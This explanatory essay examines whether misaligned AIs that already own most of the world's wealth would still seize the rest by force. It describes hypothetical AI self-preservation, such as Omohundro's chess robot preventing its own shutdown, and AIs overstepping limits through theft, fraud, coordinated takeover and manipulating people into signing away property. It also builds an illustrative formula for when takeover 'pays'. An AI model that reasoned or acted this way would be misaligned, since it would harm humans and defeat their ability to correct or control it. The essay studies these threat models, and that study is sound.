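# Whether AI takeover would pay when humans hold little of the world's wealth

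## What the question is and the ideas it needs

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked whether AI systems more capable than humans would seize control of the world. A narrower question is whether they would do so if they were already rich. Suppose AIs own 99% of all property, including land, factories, data centres and company shares, and humans own the other 1%. Would the AIs have good reason to take that last 1% by force, or would they do better to leave it alone?

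The case describes a possible future, and its figures of 99% and 1% are only illustrative. AI systems legally own no property today, and the computers they run on and any money their work earns belong to people, companies and governments. The law does let some non-humans own property, mainly companies, and a legislature could extend that right to AIs. For AIs to reach 99%, either the law would have to change in this way or AIs would have to control wealth that humans and companies still legally own.

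### Takeover and the kind of AI in question

Takeover here means that AI systems gain control of the world by force, fraud or other unlawful means, against the will of humans. Some writers use the word more broadly, to include AIs that come to run everything by working, trading and investing. In the narrow sense, the AIs in the example have not taken over if they acquired their 99% lawfully. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, adds that an AI is trying to take over only if it chooses its plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. He also assumes that the AI estimates its chance of success fairly accurately and finds it realistic. These conditions exclude an AI that gains control by accident and one that makes a hopeless attempt because it misjudges its chances.

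Expropriation is taking property from its holder without consent or payment. Burglary is one example, and a state taking farmland without paying for it is another. Takeover and expropriation often happen together, but either can happen without the other. AIs could empty a few thousand human bank accounts without controlling the world. They could also take control of the world and leave every human's house and savings untouched. So a reason for an AI to take control might not be a reason to take property, and vice versa.

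A misaligned AI is one whose goals give too little or no weight to what humans want. The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers the extreme case of an AI that gives human welfare a weight of exactly zero. Such an AI has no malice toward people, but it treats harm to them as a drawback only when the harm interferes with its goals. The question of the last 1% is about misaligned AIs. An AI that gave full weight to human wishes would leave the property alone because its owners want to keep it, whether or not taking it would be profitable.

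A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every task. Nobody has built one yet. Most of the dispute is about superintelligence, since a weaker system would be more likely to fail at takeover. But Carlsmith thinks the incentives of earlier, weaker AIs also matter a great deal, partly because those AIs could help humans make later ones safe.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that we shouldn't rely on a superintelligence being wise and therefore decent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, and he sees no reason why that skill should come with any particular final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is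 a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi. The thesis concerns what is possible, not how likely anyone is to build a misaligned superintelligence, so the rest of the argument has to assume that somebody has.

### Why almost any goal makes resources useful

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources, power and survival. (An agent here is anything that chooses its actions for the sake of their results.) The thesis is the standard reason for thinking that even an AI that cares only about pi would want human houses and savings. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had earlier speculated that a program set to prove a famous mathematical conjecture might use up the whole Earth to build computers for the job. The thesis in its current form goes back to *The Basic AI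 Drives* (2008), by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whose work Bostrom calls pioneering.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. A chess program searches through possible moves, so more computing power would let the robot search further and win more often. Money would also help, because the robot could spend it on chess books and tutors. And a robot that has been switched off wins no games, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. By the end of the example the robot is breaking into computers and robbing banks, although its designers gave it no goal involving money or power.

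Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests an urge. He observes that most people file a tax return every year without having a drive to do so. They file because not filing would cause trouble for nearly everything else they want. An AI would seek resources for the same kind of reason, and could do so very reliably without feeling an urge.

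Bostrom also gave the thesis its name and its general form. He argues that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. There might be no limit to the resources an AI could use. An AI that calculates the decimals of pi, for example, could always use more matter and energy to calculate more digits. Even a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips can have this effect, because once the AI has made them it can use further resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI keeps checking as long as it gives up nothing that matters to it by doing so and has nothing better to do. Bostrom also presented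 the thesis in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose best-known example is an AI that turns first the Earth and then more and more of the observable universe into paperclips.

Omohundro and Bostrom's reasoning, if right, shows that nearly any agent would be better off with more resources. It doesn't show how the agent would get them, and much depends on how hard they are to acquire. Omohundro's list of ways to get what others hold starts with trade and runs through manipulation and theft to domination and murder. He adds that laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm, and he wants something similar for AIs, along with cooperative goals. Bostrom allows that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do it, or for one competing with others of similar power. He also says that strategic considerations among several superintelligences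 complicate the picture in ways that nobody fully understands. That reservation applies to the example if the 99% belongs to many AIs with different goals rather than to a single AI.

His pi-calculating AI, too, turns on humans when it expects to calculate more decimals of pi by destroying them than by continuing to cooperate. The question of the last 1% is when that condition would hold.

### Expected value

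An attempt at takeover is a gamble, since it may fail. Living peacefully alongside humans is safer, though hardly free of risk. To compare a gamble with a safer choice, economists and most writers on AI risk use expected value: take each possible outcome, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results. With invented figures:

Safe choice: 1 × 80 = 80

Gamble: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

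An agent that maximizes expected value takes the safe choice here, even though the gamble would probably leave it better off. If the chance of winning rose from 70% to 90%, the gamble's expected value would be 90 and the agent would take it.

The values are measured in units that depend on the agent's goal, such as games won for the chess robot or digits for the pi calculator. Money matters only for how much of those things it can buy, so doubling an AI's wealth might exactly double its value to the AI or increase it by much less, depending on the goal. Economists call the scale that assigns these values a utility function, and they use the term "expected utility" to distinguish it from expected money.

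In *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk on his 2008 paper, Omohundro (2009) gave an economic argument that an AI would reason in this way. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles, using up time and fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards. Agents with preferences like these lose resources for nothing, and others can exploit them, so an AI able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove the inconsistency. In the limit, he argues, it would behave like the rational agent of economics textbooks. Bostrom is less sure about this step, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever exploiter loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs and may save itself effort.

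Carlsmith treats AIs as roughly expected-value reasoners, though he remarks that it is "very far from obvious" that they will be. He also describes AIs for which the expected-value calculation would come out differently or would never be made. Takeover is of no use to an AI whose task is to fetch coffee within five minutes if it can't take over the world in that time. An AI might also have something like a firm moral rule against lying or killing, and refuse a plan that scored well in every other way. The assumption is still a fair starting point, because people who fear takeover and people who think it would not be worthwhile for an AI both rely on it, and disagree largely about which numbers to use in the calculation.

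### Two traditions

The fear of takeover comes mostly from writers on AI risk, notably Omohundro, Bostrom, Carlsmith and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the subject since the early 2000s. They roughly expect that a misaligned superintelligence would take whatever it could use, including human property, if it were able to, but they disagree about how likely this outcome is. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the worry into six premises, gave each a rough probability, and arrived at about a 5% chance that by 2070 power-seeking AI would permanently disempower humanity and so destroy its long-term potential. A year later Carlsmith had raised the figure to more than 10%. His central hypothesis, which concerns power more than property, is that capable planning agents would by default have reason to gain and keep power over humans, because power helps with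 almost any objective.

Economists and political scientists who study conflict start from a different expectation, that trade is usually better than war. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says a large fraction of social scientists think war is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade, at least between rational parties who are well enough informed and able to negotiate. This view depends heavily on those conditions, and a superintelligence facing humans might not meet all of them.

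Within this tradition, the economists Mancur Olson and Martin McGuire studied rulers who live off their subjects, and Peter Leeson studied trade between bandits and the people they could rob. Thompson builds on all three in a model of a superintelligence that can either trade with humans or steal from them. He points out that economists have written little about existential risk from AI, and that most of their work weighs the danger against economic growth and assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would do harm. On social media, the economist Garett Jones has made a shorter case for trade, arguing that very powerful people and states already live alongside very weak ones and mostly trade with them. *AGI and War*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this argument reasonable but disputes it. Its objection is that people are currently the most valuable thing in the economy, so killing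 them destroys most of what a conqueror might want, but advanced AI could change that.

The camps do not divide by profession. Carlsmith lists several writers who have objected to how people argue from instrumental convergence, including the philosophers Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad. He says his own 2021 report was somewhat guilty of moving too quickly from the claim that power is useful to the claim that AIs would try to seize it. He now thinks the classic argument depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs could take over very easily and by many different routes. If success were far from certain, an AI would have to consider how bad failure would be for it and how much better success would be than its best peaceful option.

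Carlsmith's list also includes Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a running series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights and trade their labour for property instead of overthrowing human institutions. He has also argued that the less humans own, the less AIs would gain by robbing them.

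## The argument that a small human share makes takeover a bad bargain

Barnett makes this argument in several forum posts and in comments on Carlsmith's essay about AI power-seeking. An AI that wants more resources can try to take over the world and "steal everyone's stuff", or it can grow rich by working, trading and owning property within the law. It has to compare the net benefit of takeover with what it could get from this lawful alternative. Barnett separates the question of whether takeover would be worthwhile from whether it would succeed. An AI might be able to take over quite easily and still calculate that doing so would leave it slightly worse off.

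He lists several downsides of takeover. The plan could fail, and the AI might then die or face punishment. Somebody could discover the plan early, and each ally the AI recruits makes that more likely. War also tends to waste resources that both sides would have kept if they had traded.

These costs are probably too high for a weak AI, but Barnett applies the argument to strong AIs too. He points out that the benefit of takeover can fall as takeover gets easier. If humans grow weak because AIs do most of the work and own most of the wealth, humans also have less worth taking. In one comment he imagines that humans own 0.001% of all wealth. Takeover would then be rational only if that 0.001% were worth more than the cost of getting it, and he concludes that it need not be, since both would be small. Weak humans would also be less of a threat. Barnett compares the idea that AIs would have to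 kill them anyway to the idea that Jeff Bezos should rob a minimum-wage worker who threatens his power.

### The five premises

Barnett doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it seems to rest on five premises:

1. AIs have a lawful alternative. They can earn, trade and keep property, and they expect this to last.
2. The human share is small by the time takeover becomes feasible. (The human share, written h, is the fraction of total wealth that humans hold when an AI decides whether to attempt takeover.)
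3. The gain from taking the human share is proportional to its size, so 1% of the world's wealth is worth a tenth as much to an AI as 10%.
4. The cost of takeover does not shrink as fast as the human share does.
5. Takeover brings the AI nothing else that it values.

The argument applies only if AIs grow rich before they grow strong enough to take over. If an AI became able to take over tomorrow, humans would still hold 100% of the world's wealth, and the AI would have almost nothing of its own to lose. Barnett has a separate reason for not fearing an early takeover. He thinks no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise.

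The premise about cost is stronger than what Barnett says in the 0.001% comment. If the benefit and the cost are both small, the comparison could go either way. Takeover is a bad bargain only if the cost stays larger than the benefit as humans get poorer, which depends on how fighting works. The last premise is false of any AI that wants control for some other reason, such as preventing anyone from switching it off.

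### When takeover would pay

A simple formula turns the premises into a test. It is an illustration that none of these writers gives, and its figures are invented. Set the world's total wealth at 1. An AI that stays within the law keeps everything humans don't own, which is 1 − h. An AI that attempts takeover wins with probability p. The fight destroys a fraction d of the world's wealth, so the winner ends up with 1 − d, and an AI that loses ends up with nothing. The expected value of the attempt is p(1 − d), so takeover pays when

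p(1 − d) > 1 − h

or, rearranged,

h > 1 − p(1 − d)

Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the fight destroys 2% of the world's wealth. Then p(1 − d) is 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702, and takeover pays only if humans own more than about 3%. If they own 10%, the AI attacks, because 0.9702 is more than the 0.90 it would keep by staying within the law. If they own 1%, it doesn't attack, because 0.9702 is less than the 0.99 it already has. An attack would very likely succeed, but the AI would be risking 99% of the world's wealth to gain the other 1%.

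The next table keeps the damage at 2% and gives the chance of winning that the AI would need.

| Human share | Value of staying within the law | Chance of winning above which takeover pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 51% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 92% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 97% |
| 3% | 0.97 | 99% |
| 1% | 0.99 | none is high enough |

In the bottom row even certain victory isn't enough, because the fight would destroy more than humans own.

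The assumption that a failed AI loses everything is harsh, but relaxing it changes little. If the AI kept half of its lawful wealth after a failure, the threshold would fall from about 3% to about 2.5%. The values of p and d matter far more. An AI with a 99.99% chance of winning a fight that destroyed only 0.01% of the world's wealth would have a threshold of 0.02%, and a human share of 1% would then be well worth taking. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly win and do almost no damage can therefore accept the calculation and still expect takeover. The argument works only if the human share is small compared with the risk and the damage, and a share of 1% may or may not be small enough.

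The formula also treats all AIs as one owner. Suppose instead that one AI owns 5% of the world's wealth, other AIs own 94% and humans own 1%. By taking everything, the first AI would become nearly twenty times richer, with almost all of the gain coming from other AIs. With the same 2% damage, it would need only about a 5% chance of winning for the attempt to be worthwhile. The small human share would not deter it, but the strength of the other AIs might, by lowering its chance of winning. Barnett's argument therefore fits best when the AIs would act together, or when a single AI owns nearly everything.

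### Wanting something and trying to get it

In the 1% case, the AI leaves human property alone even though more wealth would still help it with almost any goal. This matters for instrumental convergence because writers on AI risk often go from claiming that agents would benefit from power or resources to claiming that they would try to get them. Bostrom makes both claims when he states the thesis, and presents the second as following from the first.

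Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help many agents achieve their goals, which he calls Goal Realization, from the claim that many agents would pursue it, which he calls Goal Pursuit. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Even Goal Pursuit is too weak to support a fear of takeover, since people pursue money every day by going to work. The fear needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

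Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds the same gap but explains it by what someone would have to give up. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on how useful it would be, what one would have to give up for it, the chance of success and the other options.

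Gallow's explanation is more useful for the question of the last 1%. A misaligned AI may lack the scruples that keep Thorstad out of the bank. Thorstad answers that nobody has given good reason to expect AIs that badly misaligned. An AI that slightly overvalued humans drinking green tea would be misaligned by the usual definitions but would threaten nobody. The known cases of AIs learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad also told GPT-4o, a language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that such models understand what people mean by an instruction, but a reply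 in a chat is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act if it could gain real power.

### What the formal results show

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their agent moves around a map with a finite number of states, each with a reward. Each way of rearranging the rewards among the states stands in for a different goal the agent might have. Moving toward a part of the map that leaves more options open is best under at least as many rearrangements as moving toward a part that leaves fewer. Shutdown is a state with no way out, so the agent tends to avoid it.

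Thorstad objects that this result is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also pile up resources at others' expense. He also doubts that counting rearrangements predicts behaviour. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting implies that most agents would choose to go there. One could reply that a clever agent wouldn't value having so many similar states, but then the number of available states is also a poor guide to what the agent would do about shutdown.

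His other example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options means that most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. An agent's values depend on how it acquired them, which for an AI means its training.

Gallow instead imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. For any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. When Sia has more than two options or makes several decisions in a row, it leans toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later. But he finds no general bias toward resources or power.

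It isn't obvious that any of these biases points toward takeover. An attack on humanity might leave a lot to chance, because its result would depend on how people responded. A bias toward options that lead to more choices can even endanger the agent. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Sia is more likely to play roulette because it leads to more possible choices.

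Gallow's randomness assumption is useful for testing whether rationality alone leads to power-seeking, but developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. They are likely to want systems that make a profit or finish large projects, and more wealth would help with either. Gallow accepts that the danger depends on which desires AIs will have, and says that finding out will take empirical work.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose an agent with randomly generated goals maximizes expected utility and must choose between two situations, one of which offers everything the other does and more. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely than not to choose the one that offers more. If that situation extends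 the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Extra money, energy or computing power might extend the range in roughly this way, since they improve an agent's chances whatever its goal.

Real choices are rarely so neat, because each option usually closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses two kinds of power. When there are four possible outcomes, the first kind lets the agent rule out one, which leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/3. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6.

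An agent that is easy to please, valuing three of the four outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, prefers the first kind of power because it gives an expected value of 1, compared with 5/6 for the second. An agent that is hard to please, valuing only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, prefers the second kind because it gives 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the first. So even when both agents want power, they want different kinds, and we can't predict their choices without knowing something about their goals.

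Tarsney argues that the thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that tempting whatever their goals. He makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without it, and for cases where seeking power has very large downsides. Barnett in effect argues that rich AIs would fall under the first exception. If an AI's goal depends only on wealth, and it can already spend 99% of the world's wealth on that goal, absolute power would add very little.

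Tarsney doesn't calculate how often an agent would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it worse off. He says this would be the most interesting calculation to make, but leaves it to later work because it needs well-motivated assumptions about the agent's goals and how bad failure would be. The threshold formula is a calculation of this sort for one kind of agent, which values wealth in proportion to its amount.

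### Carlsmith's comparison with the best benign alternative

Carlsmith's framework lists more fully what an AI would have to weigh. He first requires that the AI be able to make and carry out plans, that it consider takeover among its options, and that it care about results in the world over a period long enough for takeover to succeed and be useful. Carlsmith thinks the usual arguments are weak on this last condition. They often assume an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe, but a developer who wants an AI to make money over the next year has reason to make it care about only roughly that period.

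An AI that meets these conditions still needs incentives that favour takeover on balance. Those incentives depend on how likely takeover is to succeed, how much the AI would value the result, how bad failure would be, how strongly it objects to the steps takeover would require, and how good its best benign alternative is. One benign alternative is Barnett's lawful one. Another is to keep doing the work that people assign to it, whether or not it owns anything.

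The classic argument for fearing takeover, as Carlsmith restates it, assumes that some AIs could take over very easily. The risk of failure would then barely matter, and a slight preference for more resources would be enough to motivate takeover. A rule against killing or lying might not help much, because the AI could look for a route that technically broke no rule. Writers on AI safety call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour. If takeover is that easy, the case for expecting it is fairly clean. Carlsmith wrote in a later comment that he knows of no very clean argument for AIs that couldn't take over so easily. He sees instead a list of difficulties that gets more worrying as takeover gets easier.

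Barnett thinks the case in which an AI could take over "very easily" still leaves something out, since an easy takeover might not be worth the trouble. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that "very easily" already covers the downsides and risks Barnett describes, because takeover wouldn't be very easy if they were large enough to deter an AI.

Under the threshold formula, both sides are partly right. Easy takeover means that p is close to 1 and d is close to 0, which brings the threshold close to zero. Unless p is exactly 1 and d is exactly 0, some human share is still too small to be worth taking. But for any given share, such as 1%, takeover could become easy enough to be worthwhile. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the human share or the cost of taking it falls faster.

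A second commenter on the essay instead disputed the value of the benign alternative. He expects such AIs to put it very close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with ours and humans couldn't reliably commit to giving them a share of the future. If he is right, the alternative is worth far less than 1 − h, which makes takeover much more attractive under the formula.

### If AIs cannot own anything

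Barnett's lawful alternative to takeover is for AIs to work for wages. In one of his examples, a human hires an AI that wants only paperclips, and the AI spends its wages on them. A more skilled AI would earn more. For this to work, the AI must be able to hold money, make contracts and expect courts to enforce them.

If AIs never get those rights, an AI might still get something it values by doing its job, for instance if it values digits of pi and its owner wants many of them. If L is the value of that alternative, it replaces 1 − h, and takeover pays when p(1 − d) > L. If L is 5% of what the AI could achieve with all the world's wealth, and the fight destroys 2%, then a chance of winning of just over 5% is enough. If L is zero, any chance is enough, because the AI has nothing to lose. These figures are again invented, but they show that the argument depends heavily on AIs having something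 to lose. It would not help the argument if AIs managed 99% of the world's wealth for human owners who could lawfully take it back. Humans would still own everything, so the premise that the human share is small would also fail.

Informal or temporary arrangements would fall in between. An AI could hold assets through a company that a friendly human controls, but it would have to allow for the chance that the human changes his mind. Rights that a legislature might repeal next year are also worth less to an AI that plans a century ahead.

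The forum post *dos capital* presents AI property rights as a dilemma. If AIs lack these rights, they would find it very difficult to operate and make transactions, and the property system might stop working. If AIs have them, they would end up with all the capital even if they respected human property, and they might still eventually coordinate to seize what humans had left. The post mentions a proposal by Guive Assadi to give AIs property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system.

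If Barnett's premises hold, giving AIs property rights would make takeover less attractive to them, because they would have something to lose and, as they grew richer, less to gain from seizing the rest. Denying them those rights would preserve humans' legal claim to their wealth but give a misaligned AI its strongest reason to attack. However, rights would reduce the danger only from AIs that valued what they could lawfully buy, and only if those AIs became wealthy before any of them could take over successfully. During the transition, AIs would own little and humans a great deal, so takeover would be worth attempting at a much lower chance of success than it would later.

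### Whether the opposing view proves too much

Barnett also argues from how people behave. As he summarizes it, the opposing view is that if powerful agents around you don't fully share your values, they have a convergent instrumental reason to take over from you by force. He replies that this "proves too much", because hardly anyone on Earth fully shares his values, and the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him. If the opposing view were right, history should contain far more attempts at violent takeover than it does. He doesn't think greater intelligence would change this. If genetically engineered people became cleverer than everyone else, he would expect them to work mostly within existing institutions.

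Most people live peacefully, but this is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because very few people have ever been in a position to take over anything. Carlsmith points out that humans have roughly the same abilities as their peers, live under laws and social pressure, and often hold moral rules that they won't break. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is very likely to be wasted, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Tarsney similarly says that instrumental convergence may predict little in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything like absolute power. Thorstad observes that most people find the idea of ruling the world rather unappealing, whatever their chances of doing it. A superintelligence might have far greater abilities than anyone around it, and it might not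 share that distaste.

Better evidence would come from cases where the strong could rob the weak at little risk. Barnett offers two when he asks why retired people and small nations don't regularly lose their property to those who could take it. A commenter on another of his posts offered farm animals as a counterexample, and Barnett answered that animals have no part in our legal system and can't make contracts with us. Retired people have a part in the legal system and can make contracts, but they also vote, have children who care about them, and belong to a group that most younger people expect to join. Their safety might therefore depend on things that humans living among AIs would lack. Barnett thinks AIs might have a similar reason to protect the property of the old and weak, because they would also become obsolete.

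## How large a share humans would hold, and by what measure

Barnett's argument holds only if humans' share of wealth is small by the time AIs could take over. In his 0.001% example, the share is small because AIs do most of the work and own most of the wealth. But AIs could do nearly all the work while humans owned nearly all the property, just as horses did much of the world's farm work for centuries without owning any land.

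The human share could be measured in three ways. The labour share is the fraction of income that people receive for their work. Legal title is ownership on paper, so a company's factories count as human-owned if its shareholders are human. Effective control is the power to decide what happens to assets, whoever owns them. Barnett's argument is about the human share of wealth, which can be large even if the labour share is low.

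### Work and ownership

All the income in an economy goes either to workers or to owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and company shares. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the US labour share, the part that goes to workers, at around 60% and say it has been remarkably stable for over a century. Some economists think it has started to fall, but in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas cited work suggesting that the apparent fall comes from changes in accounting.

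*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) attributes this stability to workers and machines each being of little use without the other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, each one earns less and the people who can swing them earn more. Robots and AIs that could do every job would end this dependence, because they would stay useful however many there were. The share of income going to their owners would then rise to 100%.

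Those owners would be human, because under present law AI systems belong to whoever makes or buys them, as the legal scholar Peter Salib points out in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an episode of a podcast on AI risk. If that law stays in force, the labour share can fall to zero while humans still own everything. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder case, which they call relative disempowerment. Humans stay rich in absolute terms, living off their capital or government payments, while AIs control a growing share of the economy's resources and make more of its decisions.

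Mass unemployment would therefore not mean that the human share had become small. It might weaken Barnett's argument, though, because AIs that did all the work and owned none of the proceeds would have nothing to lose.

### If humans keep everything

Trammell and Patel are mainly interested in inequality between humans. They argue that once machines can do all the work, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who start out richest, save the most and invest for long-run growth, unless governments tax capital heavily.

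They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for income in the United States is now 0.42, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63. They think it might settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. Since the rich will probably save more and earn higher returns, it could keep rising.

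None of this makes h any smaller, because all the winners are human. A misaligned AI that became able to take over in such a world could gain 100% of the wealth, and the size of that gain would depend little on whether a million families owned the wealth or twenty.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *dos capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but finds the premises implausible. He says they implicitly assume that humans will keep holding most of the capital and will invest it sensibly, although AIs can far outthink them. They also assume that everyone will respect private property indefinitely and at any scale, even when the property is a galaxy. He finds it funny that the essay considers charitable trusts, but not AIs, as a growing class of owner.

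Trammell and Patel's reasoning supports him on that last point. If whoever saves most and invests most patiently ends up with nearly everything, an AI is a good candidate. It has no children to feed and needn't retire, so it could reinvest almost all of its income. They also remark that an AI may be much easier to commit to a policy than a human, which would help it keep to a savings plan for centuries. The only one of their conditions an AI wouldn't meet is starting out rich. So if AIs could legally own capital, the human share might fall towards zero without anyone breaking the law. If they couldn't, Barnett's premises about a lawful alternative and a small human share would probably both fail.

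Mowshowitz thinks AIs would be more likely to seize human property if humans weren't losing it fast enough. He says that, historically, groups with a large part of a society's wealth but little power have commonly lost that wealth to people who went on respecting one another's property. Barnett could accept this point about large holdings, since his argument also implies that a rich and weak humanity is a tempting target. He would deny that it applies once humans hold very little.

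The human share of wealth could also fall without any fighting. Simon Lermen, in *On Owning Galaxies*, thinks an advanced AI could surely find a way to get people to sign away everything they own in a legally binding form. The human share would then fall whether or not a court called that fraud.

In a comment on Lermen's post, the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. He defends the survival of money as one possibility among many if AIs follow the instructions their developers wrote. Trammell and Patel's scenario seems best read the same way. It is most plausible for obedient AIs, which wouldn't attempt takeover. For misaligned AIs, it describes how property would be distributed at the start but doesn't predict what they would do about it.

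### How industrialists outgrew the landowners

A blogger who writes as Beren gives the best-known argument that the human share would shrink peacefully. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowning aristocrats held almost all the capital in most societies and ran their politics. Factories, canals and railways needed huge investments, so the aristocrats should have been well placed to own the new economy. Within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best. In some countries this happened violently, but in many others the industrialists grew rich faster, without anyone having to seize the estates. Beren expects the same to happen to humans, even if they own all the capital at the start and the rule of law survives.

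Part of the explanation is that new wealth took forms the old owners didn't understand. A landowner knew what a field would yield but had little idea what a steel mill would earn. Investing across the whole economy would have solved this, but that is hard even now. An index fund buys shares in large established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones. Many new companies need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares.

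The other part is leakage. To keep the whole economy, humans would have to capture all the new value that AIs create. If 1% of it went to AIs in each "economic generation", roughly the time it takes for new businesses to replace old ones, humans would have 99% after one generation, about 98% after two, and 10% after about 230. But Beren thinks the fraction that goes to existing owners today is probably below half. If humans kept half each time, their share would fall below 10% after four generations. Faster growth would also make each generation shorter. He expects the whole change to take many decades or even centuries, with humans growing richer in absolute terms throughout.

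Unlike AIs, industrialists could own factories. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* objects that the existing system recognises no AI property rights, and that Beren seems to assume AIs would have the leverage to change this. Without a change in the law, the value that leaks could reach AIs only through informal arrangements with friendly humans.

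*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to doubt the comparison even if AIs get those rights. Newcomers can beat the rich today because talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX existed and gave it far more money than SpaceX had for most of its history, but SpaceX still far outperformed it. An AI can be copied, so anyone with enough money could have as many copies of the world's best engineer as they liked. The post concludes that people who hold significant capital when AI replaces labour will have a permanent advantage.

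It also predicts that the price of talent will fall steeply as copies compete for work. This complicates Barnett's argument, in which AIs get rich partly by earning wages. If a thousand identical AIs bid for every job, wages may barely cover the cost of running them, and saving up 99% of the world's wealth would take a very long time. AIs that founded and owned businesses might do much better. So the comparison with industrialists works better if AIs can be owners from early on than if they begin as workers.

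Another forum post, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, borrows Beren's comparison to describe a future in which humans and AIs share power and nobody steals humanity's wealth. But the industrialists grew rich under governments that the landowners largely ran, and the owner of a single mill had no prospect of conquering the county. A superintelligence might be able to seize property long before it was rich enough that seizing it was not worthwhile. Beren says that his account relies on peace, and warns that if humans did manage to confiscate everything AIs produced, the AIs would have a clear incentive to coordinate against them, and it is unclear that humans would win.

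### Owning assets without controlling them

Humans could legally own all the world's capital and still have little control over it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives very little, because people receive cash and can influence the companies only by voting for politicians who regulate them. A state investment fund gives somewhat more, since the government can act as a shareholder. If citizens own shares themselves, they can vote on company policy directly. Citizens have the most control when each owns particular machines and has a switch that can shut them down or even destroy them. A person might get the same income under any of these schemes, but what they could do if the income stopped would differ.

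Beren thinks shareholders have limited control even now, because managers know and care far more about a company than an investor with a small stake in each of five hundred companies. AI managers would be even harder to supervise. He suggests that the practical point of no return may come long before AIs own most of the wealth. *Keeping capital is the challenge*, another forum post, adds that as convincing forgeries become easy to make, owners may become unable to prove what they own or check that they are receiving everything they are owed.

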